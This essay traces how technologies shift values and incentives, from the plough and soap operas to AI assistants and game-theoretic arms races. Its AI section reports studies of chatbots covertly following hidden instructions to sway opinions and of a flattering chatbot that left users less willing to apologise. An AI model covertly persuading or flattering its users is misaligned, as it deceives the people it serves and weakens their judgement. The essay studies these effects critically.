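In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that beliefs about women's place in society originated in farming tools. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it, whereas using a hoe or digging stick does not. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, which women and children usually did, and a mother can't safely mind a toddler while driving oxen. So men worked in the fields, women worked at home, and over generations people came to regard this arrangement as natural.

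In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the idea using records of pre-industrial life in more than 1,100 ethnic groups, 159 of which had the plough. On a scale from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women farm), groups with the plough scored 0.88 points lower than those without it, after adjusting for differences in climate, livestock and political organisation. They then matched 7,612 modern languages to these groups and used population maps to estimate what share of each country's people descend from plough users.

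The share of a country's people whose ancestors used the plough predicts women's participation in work, business ownership and politics today. In 2000, about 51 per cent of women were in the labour force in the average country. After allowing for national income, the predicted rate is about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everybody's ancestors used the plough than in one where nobody's did. The predicted share of firms with a female owner is also 15 points lower, and women's share of parliamentary seats is about 5 points lower.

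Employment is an indirect measure of values, because it also depends on laws and wages. The World Values Survey asks people directly whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Agreement ranged from 3.6 per cent in Iceland to 99.6 per cent in Egypt. Within a single country, people in districts where everyone's ancestors ploughed were about 10 points more likely to agree than people in districts where nobody's did, although the true gap could be anything from zero to about 20 points. Women's employment hardly differed between these districts. The employment gap was about 4 points in census data on 4.5 million women in eight countries, which recorded each woman's own ethnicity.

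None of this proves that the plough was the cause, because societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt it. Alesina and colleagues therefore looked at crops. A plough helps a great deal with wheat, barley and rye, which need large areas of deep, flat soil prepared quickly, but much less with sorghum and millet. Soil and climate don't depend on anyone's beliefs, so if land suited to wheat led people to plough, and their descendants now have less equal views about men and women, the beliefs can't have come first. The researchers found both links, and the estimated effect on women's employment rose to about 22 points.

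The method works only if the crops affected women's lives solely through the plough. That looks false for employment. Many more women work today in places with land suited to sorghum and millet, yet having such land barely predicts whether people used the plough, so something else about those crops or places must matter. The method also fails a standard statistical check for employment, though it passes for firm ownership and parliamentary seats.

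The children of immigrants are better evidence that values are involved. Alesina and colleagues studied about 57,000 women who were born in the United States to immigrant parents and faced the same American laws and employers. Women whose fathers came from a plough country were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Among married women the gap was 9 points, rising to 14 when both parents came from the same plough country. Women whose husbands' fathers came from plough countries were about 6 points less likely to work. Emigrants are not typical of the countries they leave, and they may settle near one another and recreate some of the old rules. Still, these women had probably never seen an ox-drawn plough, and its influence apparently reached them through their families.

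The plough seems to have mattered only where people depended on it. In Mongolia, groups that had ploughs got just 6 to 15 per cent of their food from farming, and ancestral plough use there made no clear difference to women's employment. It made no clear difference in the Philippines either, and nobody has explained why. Plough ancestry accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in women's employment between countries.

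Whether this was value drift depends on what the earliest plough farmers would have thought of their descendants' beliefs, and they left no record. Presumably they wanted more grain and did not plan to change the position of women. The historian Fernand Braudel held that in Mesopotamia the plough arrived with a shift from mother goddesses and priestesses to male gods and priests. If he was right, some people at the time, such as the priestesses, would probably have objected.

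The reasons for the norm are easier to examine than its first adopters' opinions. Alesina and colleagues treat such beliefs as rules of thumb, which save people from working out the best course every time. The rule that men work outside the home and women inside it had a practical basis in villages that farmed with ploughs, even if it was unfair, but it has none in an office. Someone who holds the belief today may sincerely endorse it, but she should be less confident in it if she learns that her ancestors acquired it because ploughs were heavy. People can also revise it. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 per cent in 1950 to 46 per cent in 1970.

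### Soap operas in Brazil

The norms that came from using the plough probably took centuries to form, but television had its effect within a generation. In Brazil the average number of children per woman fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no population policy and for a time banned advertising for contraceptives. Over the same period, most of the country began watching the evening soap operas of one network, Rede Globo. The families in these soaps were much smaller than the audience's. In 115 soaps from 1965 to 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21 per cent had one.

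Globo's signal reached different places in different years, so La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, could compare each area with its own past and with areas still waiting for the signal. This comparison would be misleading if Globo had gone first to places where families were already shrinking, but governments often granted broadcasting licences as political favours, for example to companies linked to congressmen whose votes they needed. The study also found that, across 3,475 areas, fertility fell only after the signal arrived. Current births were not predicted by a signal that was still years away or by one in a neighbouring area.

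In areas with the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 9.5 per cent instead of 10. According to the published paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), 1.6 extra years of schooling for women would have had a similar effect. The signal explains about 7 per cent of the national decline in fertility, so most of the decline would have happened without it.

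Several findings suggest that the soaps' stories helped reduce births, beyond any effect of television keeping couples busy in the evening. A rival network that relied on Mexican and American imports had no significant effect on fertility. Globo's effect was larger for women close in age to that year's heroines, and in years after soaps about people rising in society. Parents also named their children after characters. The chance that an area's 20 most popular baby names included one from that year's main characters was 33 per cent where Globo's signal was available and 8.5 per cent where it was not.

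Some of this influence was deliberate. The military government subsidised television sets to build a unified national culture, but several of Globo's writers opposed the regime. They used their plots to criticise religious tradition and machismo and to show women with careers. Television thus exposed small-town viewers to the values of a few big-city writers. *Television and Divorce* (2009), a companion study, found that the share of women who were separated or divorced also rose after the signal arrived.

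The ages of the women who changed their behaviour are evidence against calling this drift, though a devout grandmother in 1965 might well have done so. The 2008 version of the fertility study found no significant effect among women aged 15 to 24, an 8 per cent fall in births among those aged 25 to 34, and an 11 per cent fall among those aged 35 to 44. Many of these older women already had children and decided to stop. A mother of four who decides against a fifth knows what raising a child involves, so her choice is better informed than most. The soaps may have shown her that a small family was respectable without changing what she wanted. But the census recorded only births and marriages, so we can't tell from it whether these women were later glad of their decisions.

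### Cable television in Indian villages

A 2009 study by Robert Jensen and Emily Oster examined women's attitudes in rural India before and after their villages got cable television. Interviewers visited 2,700 households in 180 villages each year from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable during that time. Jensen and Oster compared each woman's answers before and after cable arrived, and used villages whose cable access had not changed to account for national trends. Within a year of getting cable, women were less likely to find wife-beating acceptable and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also had more say in household decisions and had fewer children.

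Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results from the original data and code but found serious weaknesses. Cable had essentially no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. Interviewers had asked about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife, and the answers for three of them didn't change. The share of women who rejected beating in every situation didn't rise either.

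The original paper wrongly described the question whose answers changed most. It said the question was about a wife whose family failed to provide expected jewellery or money, but because of a recent dowry murder, the interviewers had instead asked about a wife who misused household money. Without this question, the overall effect on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also warn that the survey was too small to detect modest effects reliably, so some of its positive results may be due to chance.

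Women may also have learned from television which answers sounded modern, and given those answers without changing their minds. This objection applies less to Jensen and Oster's findings on fertility, because a pregnancy is harder to misreport than an opinion.

Of these changes, a shift in women's views about beating would be the easiest to defend as progress, but the evidence that it happened is the weakest. A woman who stops accepting that her husband may hit her has an obvious reason, since she is the one he hits. Her earlier acceptance may have depended on believing that all husbands hit their wives, and a television serial could correct that belief.

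### How tools change values

A tool makes some activities cheaper than others, and people tend to adopt values that suit what they now do. Alesina and colleagues explain the plough's influence with a standard model of cultural evolution, in which beliefs spread when the people who hold them do well. Suppose that in a farming region, families with strict roles for men and women do 10 per cent better in each generation, and that young people copy families in proportion to their success. The odds of the norm are the share of families that hold it divided by the share that don't, and they grow by a fixed factor:

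new odds = old odds × 1.1

If 1 per cent of families held the norm at first, half would hold it after about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years. The norm can spread this way without anyone arguing for it. If factories then replace farms and the norm no longer helps or hurts, the factor becomes 1 and the norm stays as common as it was. This would explain why a belief can last for centuries after people stop using the tool that spread it. Laws can also sustain the norm. A society that believes women belong at home may deny them property, which makes staying at home the sensible choice.

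Tools also change who depends on whom. Spouses who both grow food can each manage without the other for a while. If only the husband can work the plough, his wife has less to bargain with, and he may get his way more often even if neither has changed their mind about anything. But their children grow up seeing his authority as normal. Friedrich Engels blamed property instead, arguing that intensive farming created private wealth, which men monopolised and used to control their wives. Alesina and colleagues adjusted for land inheritance rules and where couples lived after marriage, and the link with the plough remained.

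Media can change values faster than farming tools can, because media change what people see others do. Most people judge what is normal from the few dozen families they know. A Brazilian woman in 1975 might have known no childless woman of 40 but watched one on television six nights a week. Television can mislead viewers as well as inform them, since the families in Brazilian soap operas were far smaller and richer than real ones.

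Finally, tools determine which skills people practise. Calculators have made long division rare, and few people regret this. But if someone stops practising a skill she uses to form her values, such as weighing two sides of an argument, the effects could extend well beyond that skill. AI assistants make this a practical concern because they can weigh arguments for their users.

### AI assistants and opinions

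An AI writing assistant helps people write more in less time, but it can also change their opinions, even though they decide which suggestions to keep. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue that it is good, and others had one set up to argue that it is bad. Independent judges found that the posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and the writers' own opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards.

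This short experiment used a language model from the GPT-3 generation and surveyed people right after they wrote, so it couldn't show whether the opinions lasted. Larger experiments in 2026 followed people for weeks or months, and most found that the effect fades.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) includes a pilot study of 4,423 people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. When social media came up, the chatbot followed a hidden instruction either to argue that it benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. While the instruction was active, people whose chatbot argued for the benefits were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media than people who got the balanced account. About three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

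One effect lasted longer. For most of the follow-up, people who had heard only the favourable side were about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. This is a belief about facts, not a value, but it can still affect what people do. A mother who thinks scientists aren't worried about social media may give her daughter a phone earlier.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. A conversation with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterward, and one with a human moved them by 7.3. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the humans' effect, at 0.4 points, was no longer detectable. In another part of the study, the AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither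 had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

A remaining shift of 1.9 points is small for any one person, but it deserves more attention than the same shift from a human persuader because a company with a popular assistant could move hundreds of millions of people in the same direction.

Results on moral questions are mixed. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) followed up 521 people in Britain and found no significant effect on their perceptions of refugees after two weeks, although the study could easily have missed a small one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgement were still present after 14 to 16 days. It addresses values more directly than the other studies, but two weeks is a short time to call a change lasting, since effects in larger studies shrank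 considerably over several months. The study was also planned around samples of only a few dozen people, so its estimates may be inflated. It measured only judgements and not behaviour.

Using an assistant every day might affect people differently from having one conversation. If each week of use shifts an opinion slightly and part of the shift wears off, the opinion will settle when the new shift each week equals the amount that wears off. In the pilot on social media, the effect took roughly four weeks to fall by half, so steady use could in principle keep an opinion shifted well beyond the effect of a single week. But in the main experiment, on universal basic income, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect on political views, which is evidence against a large build-up.

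Eight weeks is short compared with the decades in which Globo dominated Brazilian television. Political opinions are also hard to change, because people have often thought about them before and keep hearing from the other side. Globo had little competition, and its viewers were not expecting an argument about family size. The evidence is therefore reassuring about elections but much less so about matters on which people have no settled view, such as how much privacy a friend deserves or what makes a job worth doing. Nobody has run a trial long enough to measure gradual changes in those views.

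### Skills and judgement

The evidence on skills is more worrying. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had never had it. They didn't realise they had learned less. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and did no significant harm to exam results.

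Adults learning a new skill can have the same problem. In a randomised experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and those without one scored 67 per cent. Experts may lose skills they already have. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection system. Afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. That comparison wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

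Getting worse at algebra does not change a person's values. Most of these people would presumably accept some loss of skill if the tool were always available, as drivers accept that they no longer remember routes. Moral judgement is different, because a person needs it to decide whether the tool's advice is good.

Myra Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing this in two experiments with about 1,600 people, reported in 2025. Some participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that tended to take their side. Compared with people whose chatbot was less flattering, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions over a short period, so they don't show whether the chatbot damaged anyone's relationships.

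This is the clearest case of drift among the AI studies. Few people would say beforehand that they wanted an adviser that made them less willing to repair a friendship, and the chatbot gave participants no new information about the quarrel. Yet a company that relied on customer ratings would conclude that the flattering version was the better product.

### Drift or persuasion

Approval after the fact is therefore as unreliable for tools as it is for drugs. A better test is to tell people how a tool changed their opinion and see whether they keep the new one. Suppose researchers told half of the participants in the social media pilot that the chatbot had been instructed to argue one side, and showed them the strongest evidence for the other. If their opinions moved back, the chatbot had worked by withholding information. If they kept the new opinion and could defend it, they had probably been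 persuaded by reasons. The follow-up would need to last several months, since an opinion that fades on its own would otherwise look like one that people had reconsidered.

Researchers could try a version of this test on older tools by explaining Boserup's theory to people who think men have more right to jobs than women, then asking a month later whether they still think so. Most would probably keep their view, which would show only that the belief is firm. Researchers would learn more from the reasons people gave, and from whether those reasons applied to anyone who doesn't plough.

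The design of an assistant affects how easily its users could pass such a test. Erler and Müller discuss two proposals for AI systems that give moral advice. One would work out what a person's stated values imply for a decision. This would protect her from the developer's opinions, but if her values were mistaken, it would help her act on the mistake more efficiently. The other would question her as Socrates did and leave the conclusion to her. Her values might change, but she would have heard the reasons and could repeat them to someone else.

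Either kind of adviser could be dishonest. Erler and Müller warn that a company might steer users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners, and they want every recommendation to come with a detailed justification. That would help with a single piece of bad advice, but less with a slant spread over thousands of reasonable answers, each with a sound justification. A user can't detect such a slant from her own conversations, but an outside researcher could by asking the assistant the same questions many times and counting which side it favours.

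## How a new weapon can make everyone worse off: game theory

A tool can also do harm without changing what anyone values. The fishing crews wanted the same things after they bought sonar as before, and they still emptied the bay. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how. In a game, each player has a set of options, and each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number for how good it is by that player's own values. A new weapon adds options, so the players can end up with an outcome they all like less than the old one, even if they rank the old outcomes as they did before.

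### Two states and a weapon

Suppose two neighbouring states live in peace and each gets a payoff of 3. Engineers then discover how to build a new weapon. A state that builds it alone can take land or dictate terms, so it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both build it, neither can bully the other, but both have paid for weapons and fear war, so each gets 1.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
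| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both build and each gets 1. This is a social equilibrium, because a state that scrapped its weapon alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both states would still prefer the world before the discovery. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

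Real planners have reasoned in a similar way. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives an example in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a 1903 memo, British army planners considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. A railway would give Britain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The planners favoured building. Jervis points out that they never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

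The states in this example are somewhat greedy, since each would rather dominate its neighbour than live in peace. Suppose instead that neither wants to dominate anyone, so a lone builder gets only 2 for its expensive and unnecessary weapon. The unarmed state still gets 0, because it lives at the other's mercy. Holding back is now the best reply to a neighbour who holds back, but building is still the best reply to one who builds. Jervis compares such situations to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who doubts the others will run after a rabbit. If A thinks B will build with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

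holding back = 3 × (1 − p)

building = 2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

A state does better by building the weapon when p, the probability that the other state builds it, is above one half. Two entirely peaceful states will therefore arm out of fear if each thinks the other probably will, even though better values have removed the temptation to build.

States that expect to coexist for a long time can sometimes both hold back even in the harsher game. Suppose each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to build permanently if the other ever builds. A state that cheats then gets 4 a year until its rival catches up and 1 a year afterwards, instead of 3 throughout. If the rival catches up after one year, cheating is the better choice only when the chance that the game continues from each year to the next is below one third. If catching up takes two years, cheating is better whenever that chance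 is below 58 per cent, and if it takes five years, below 80 per cent. A government that cares little about the future behaves as if the chance were low. The promise also gives no protection against a weapon that could destroy the rival before it responded.

### Attack and defence

Jervis calls it a "security dilemma" when the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade, so other countries had reason to worry whatever the British intended.

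The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and one way to measure this is by cost. Suppose a state spends an extra $100 million on its forces, its neighbour can restore its safety for $50 million, and the first state can answer that for $25 million. If each response continues to cost half as much as the last, the total never exceeds $200 million. If each response instead costs one and a half times as much as the last, the tenth step costs about $3.8 billion, and the race continues until one state runs out of money or gives up.

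Another way is to ask whether armies already in place do better by attacking or by waiting, which matters most in a crisis. Before 1914 European leaders had seen Bismarck win short wars with limited losses by attacking, and they expected the next war to go the same way, so each government feared mobilising more slowly than its rivals. In fact trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the combatants had known this, they would have hurried to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. War might still have come, but nobody would have had to rush into it. Leaders act on the payoffs they expect, so a mistaken belief about a weapon can do as much damage as the weapon itself.

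It also matters whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A line of forts cannot invade anybody, so a state that spends its money on forts gives its neighbours some evidence that it is peaceful. A state that buys tanks gives them much less, because tanks are useful for both purposes. Combining the two questions gives Jervis four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
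|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors | States alarm each other, but most can be fairly secure |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Aggression can succeed, but others get some warning | Safest: peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

He places Europe before the First World War close to the most dangerous world because of what its leaders believed. If they had understood the same technology better, they would have been in the safest one.

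Weapons can often be used for both offense and defense. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its advancing troops, even though such missiles seem purely defensive because they can be used only once enemy planes arrive. Strong forts can also free an aggressor to attack somewhere else. Jervis accepts this and claims only that some weapons are clearly more useful for one purpose than the other.

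### Fear of a surprise attack

Once both states have the weapon, each has to decide whether to use it before the other does. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, analysed this choice in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American think tank RAND. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

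A simple calculation shows when fear is enough to start a war. Suppose striking first would cost a state a, since even a successful attack means a war, and being struck first would cost it a larger amount, b. If nobody strikes, it loses nothing. A state that puts probability q on being attacked expects to lose q × b by waiting and a by striking. It therefore strikes when:

q > a/b

If b is 100 and a is 60, the state strikes only when it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If a is only 20, perhaps because a surprise attack would destroy most of the rival's weapons, that threshold falls to 20 per cent, even if the state's leaders hate war just as much.

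Schelling states the rule more generally, comparing the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from waiting by mistake. Here the loss is a for a mistaken attack, because there would otherwise have been peace, and b − a for a mistaken wait. The state strikes when the odds of being attacked exceed a/(b − a), which is the same condition as before.

The most effective remedy is to protect the weapons a state would use to retaliate. Suppose an attacker loses 20 if its first strike destroys all the victim's weapons and 100 if it destroys none, with the loss rising evenly as more of the weapons survive.

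| Share of the victim's weapons that survive | Cost of striking first (a) | Cost of being struck (b) | A state strikes if it thinks an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Half | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 95% | 96 | 100 | 96% |

As the surviving share grows, the threshold approaches 1, and striking first makes sense only if a frightened government is almost certain it will be attacked. Its rival faces the same calculation, so an attack also becomes less likely. The damage from retaliation probably rises faster than the model assumes, since a handful of surviving nuclear weapons could destroy an attacker's largest cities.

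The number of weapons a state has matters much less than how many would survive an attack. Schelling writes that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. This reasoning also reverses some common ideas about which weapons are defensive. A missile that can hit only cities cannot disarm an enemy, so it gives its owner no reason to strike first. A shield over a state's own cities could be alarming, because the state would have less to lose by starting a war. Jervis concludes that although nobody can defend a city against a nuclear attack, a secure ability to retaliate has much the same stabilising effect as an advantage for the defence.

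Sometimes a state should even pay to make its rival safer. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

### How fear spreads

Schelling found that when both players calculate coolly and know each other's basic chance of attacking through malice or error, either both choose to wait or both choose to strike. Fear does not build up gradually, with each side's suspicion feeding the other's. Suppose a is 20, b is 100, and each state's basic chance of attacking is 15 per cent. Both are below the 20 per cent threshold, so both choose to wait, and the chance that at least one attacks anyway is about 28 per cent. If a coup raises one state's basic chance from 15 to 25 per cent, its rival now prefers to strike. The first state can work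 this out, so it prefers to strike too, and war becomes certain.

Gradual escalation occurs when the players are nervous or rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and with the same equipment, rules that make one error rarer make the other more common. A state that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will sensibly accept more false alarms. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to accept more false alarms too, so both states act rationally and end up in more danger. In one version of Schelling's model, both would be better off with no warning systems at all, and an inspector might be able to confirm that neither had one. An agreement merely to make the systems less sensitive would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can see a radar station but not the instructions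 for interpreting its signals.

Understanding the game does not always help the players. Jervis thinks the 1950s, when the superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles, would have been riskier if leaders had understood the danger, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. The same understanding later led both sides to replace those weapons with better protected ones, which may have made later crises safer.

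### How many people hold the weapon

So far there have been only two players. Suppose there are n holders of a weapon, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of using it in a given year through malice, madness or accident, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of them uses it that year is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With nine holders, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, the chance of at least one use in a given year is about 0.9 per cent. With a thousand holders who are each just as likely to use the weapon, it is about 63 per cent. The chance of at least one use would reach 50 per cent after about 77 years with nine holders and after about eight months with a thousand.

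Modest improvements in people's values would not offset the spread of the weapon. If each of the thousand holders became half as likely to use it, the yearly chance of use would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. For the thousand to be as safe as nine holders, each would have to become about 110 times less likely to use it. With a million holders, each person's yearly chance of using it would have to be about one in 100 million to keep the total near 1 per cent. In a group that large, most of the risk would come from the few least restrained people, and an enhancement that made the average person kinder might not affect them.

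The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in 2019 as the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how the world is governed. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's description of the present arrangement, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

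Bostrom's main thought experiment imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online outline of his paper, lists this as one of several types of vulnerability, along with the "safe first strike", in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Easy nuclear weapons correspond to the calculation with a thousand holders, and the safe first strike corresponds to a low value of a/b.

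It was not obvious beforehand that nuclear weapons would be hard to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but Nielsen calculates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. The main obstacle has been the scarcity of suitable nuclear material, which governments control fairly well. If a cheaper method had been physically possible, the world of the 1940s would have been much more dangerous, even if people's values had been the same.

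A weapon can be a grave threat without being both easy to get and extremely destructive. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that harm that is harder to cause must be more severe to pose the same danger. For example, a 63 per cent yearly chance of a million deaths and a 0.9 per cent yearly chance of 70 million deaths both have an expected toll of about 630,000 deaths a year.

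### Does science put destruction within everyone's reach?

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, describes a trend that would lead towards Bostrom's vulnerable world. In his model, a deeper understanding of nature gives individuals and small groups more power to do both good and harm. If the power to do harm keeps growing, at some point a small group will be able to threaten everyone, which Nielsen calls "democratizing Armageddon". He thinks the good and harmful uses are hard to separate because both depend on the same knowledge. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons.

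*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not wipe out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though only by spending a large share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks that by 2026 much smaller groups could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction.

However, violence between individuals has fallen over the past four centuries, even though individual power has grown enormously. In response, Nielsen offers an alternative model in which laws, norms and institutions supply enough safety to keep up with that growth. The supply is uneven. Companies provide safety when customers can see the danger and will punish them for it. For example, airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Companies provide much less when the harm is slow or falls on outsiders,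 as with asbestos and air pollution.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that nobody has shown him a data series with such a trend, whether for guns, germs or computers. He also fears that planning for extreme and unlikely cases produces bad policy. Nielsen's curve is a sketch, not based on measurements. But the record of past attacks is a poor test of the curve, because it would show nothing unusual until somebody used a new weapon.

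The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is evidence for both sides. In the 1980s and 1990s it sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone on Earth, which confirms that a few people do have such aims. It had money, technical skill, and chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. It injured thousands of people but fell far short of its goal, so at that time motive and considerable resources were not enough to achieve it.

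Nielsen extends his argument to brain-computer interfaces and other ways of enhancing people. Some supporters see these as protection against a hostile AI, but he warns that they could speed up the development of technologies that nobody can defend against. He isn't sure whether they would ease or worsen the underlying problem.

### Which tools are dangerous

Five features make a tool dangerous in these models, and the opposite of each makes it safer.

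| Dangerous feature | Why it matters | Safer opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is easier than defence | A lone builder gains more, and each step of an arms race is larger than the last | Defence is cheaper than attack |
| Striking first brings an advantage | A small suspicion is enough to justify an attack | Victims keep the ability to retaliate |
| Many people can get it cheaply | It becomes likely that somebody will use it | Few people can get it |
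| Owners can hide that they have it | Rivals respond late, so cheating pays, and honest states can't prove that they are unarmed | Outsiders can check |
| The harm is irreversible | Nobody gets a later chance to punish cheating or learn from a mistake | People can repair the damage |

These features matter most in combination. Matches are cheap, easy to hide and available to almost everyone, and starting a fire is much easier than putting one out. Even so, cities rarely burn down, because a single fire usually does limited damage. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, including fire-resistant materials, alarms and inspections. Matches are still dangerous, but people have made buildings safer. This approach depends on surviving early disasters and learning from them, which might not be possible with an engineered pandemic.

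Hiding the existence of a weapon encourages mistrust, and Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. But hiding the location of a weapon that everyone knows about can be stabilising. A missile submarine is hard to destroy because it is hard to find, so its owner has less reason to fire early. Ideally, rivals could count each other's submarines but not track them.

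A helpful tool improves its owner's position without worsening anyone else's, and ideally becomes safer as more people use it. The idea of favouring such tools is old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in Warring States China who developed and spread techniques for defending cities to make aggressive war impractical. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) defines the modern version as slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up those that increase safety.

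### Vaccines and encryption

Vaccines have nearly all the safer features. They help defenders, give no advantage to whoever moves first, and become more useful to everyone as more people take them. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, vaccinating two thirds of the population with a fully effective vaccine brings the average down to one, and with slightly more coverage the outbreak dies out. People who refuse the vaccine can therefore benefit from everyone else's, so the usual problem is that too few people take it, whereas in an arms race too many states build the weapon.

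A secret vaccine could be dangerous because a government that had protected its own population could release a germ at much less risk to itself, just as a missile shield over its cities would make it safer to start a nuclear war. Publishing the vaccine and sharing it with rivals removes most of that advantage. Widespread immunity can also make a particular germ useless as a weapon, which is why Nielsen argues that a technology's danger depends on the world it arrives in as well as on the laws of nature.

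Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, also favours defenders. Scrambling a message takes a fraction of a second, and reading it without the key is impractical as long as the method has no serious weakness. Encrypting one person's bank details doesn't make anyone else's less secure, so ordinary users face no security dilemma.

However, encryption also makes it easier to hide plans to build a weapon, among other things, so whether it is stabilising depends on how people use it. Some uses would make weapons easier to detect without exposing everyone's secrets. Nielsen mentions a form of encryption that lets computers work on scrambled data. A company that makes DNA to order could use it to check whether a customer had ordered a dangerous sequence, without learning anything about harmless orders. Similar methods could let inspectors confirm facts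 about a nuclear warhead without learning its design. He considers such tools promising, but does not think anyone yet knows how to make large-scale surveillance both effective and safe from abuse by those who run it.

### What the models leave out

The payoffs in these examples are invented, and real governments don't know their own payoffs precisely, let alone their rivals'. Treating a government as a single player is also a simplification. Schelling observes that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, since officials differ in their values and in what they think the enemy intends. The access calculation assumes that holders act independently, but one use of a weapon might provoke further uses or frighten the remaining holders into restraint.

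The models also largely leave out negotiation. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. Each country gave up some ability to attack in return for greater safety at home. The arrangement eventually collapsed, but it lasted more than a decade, longer than we would expect from a game with only two options.

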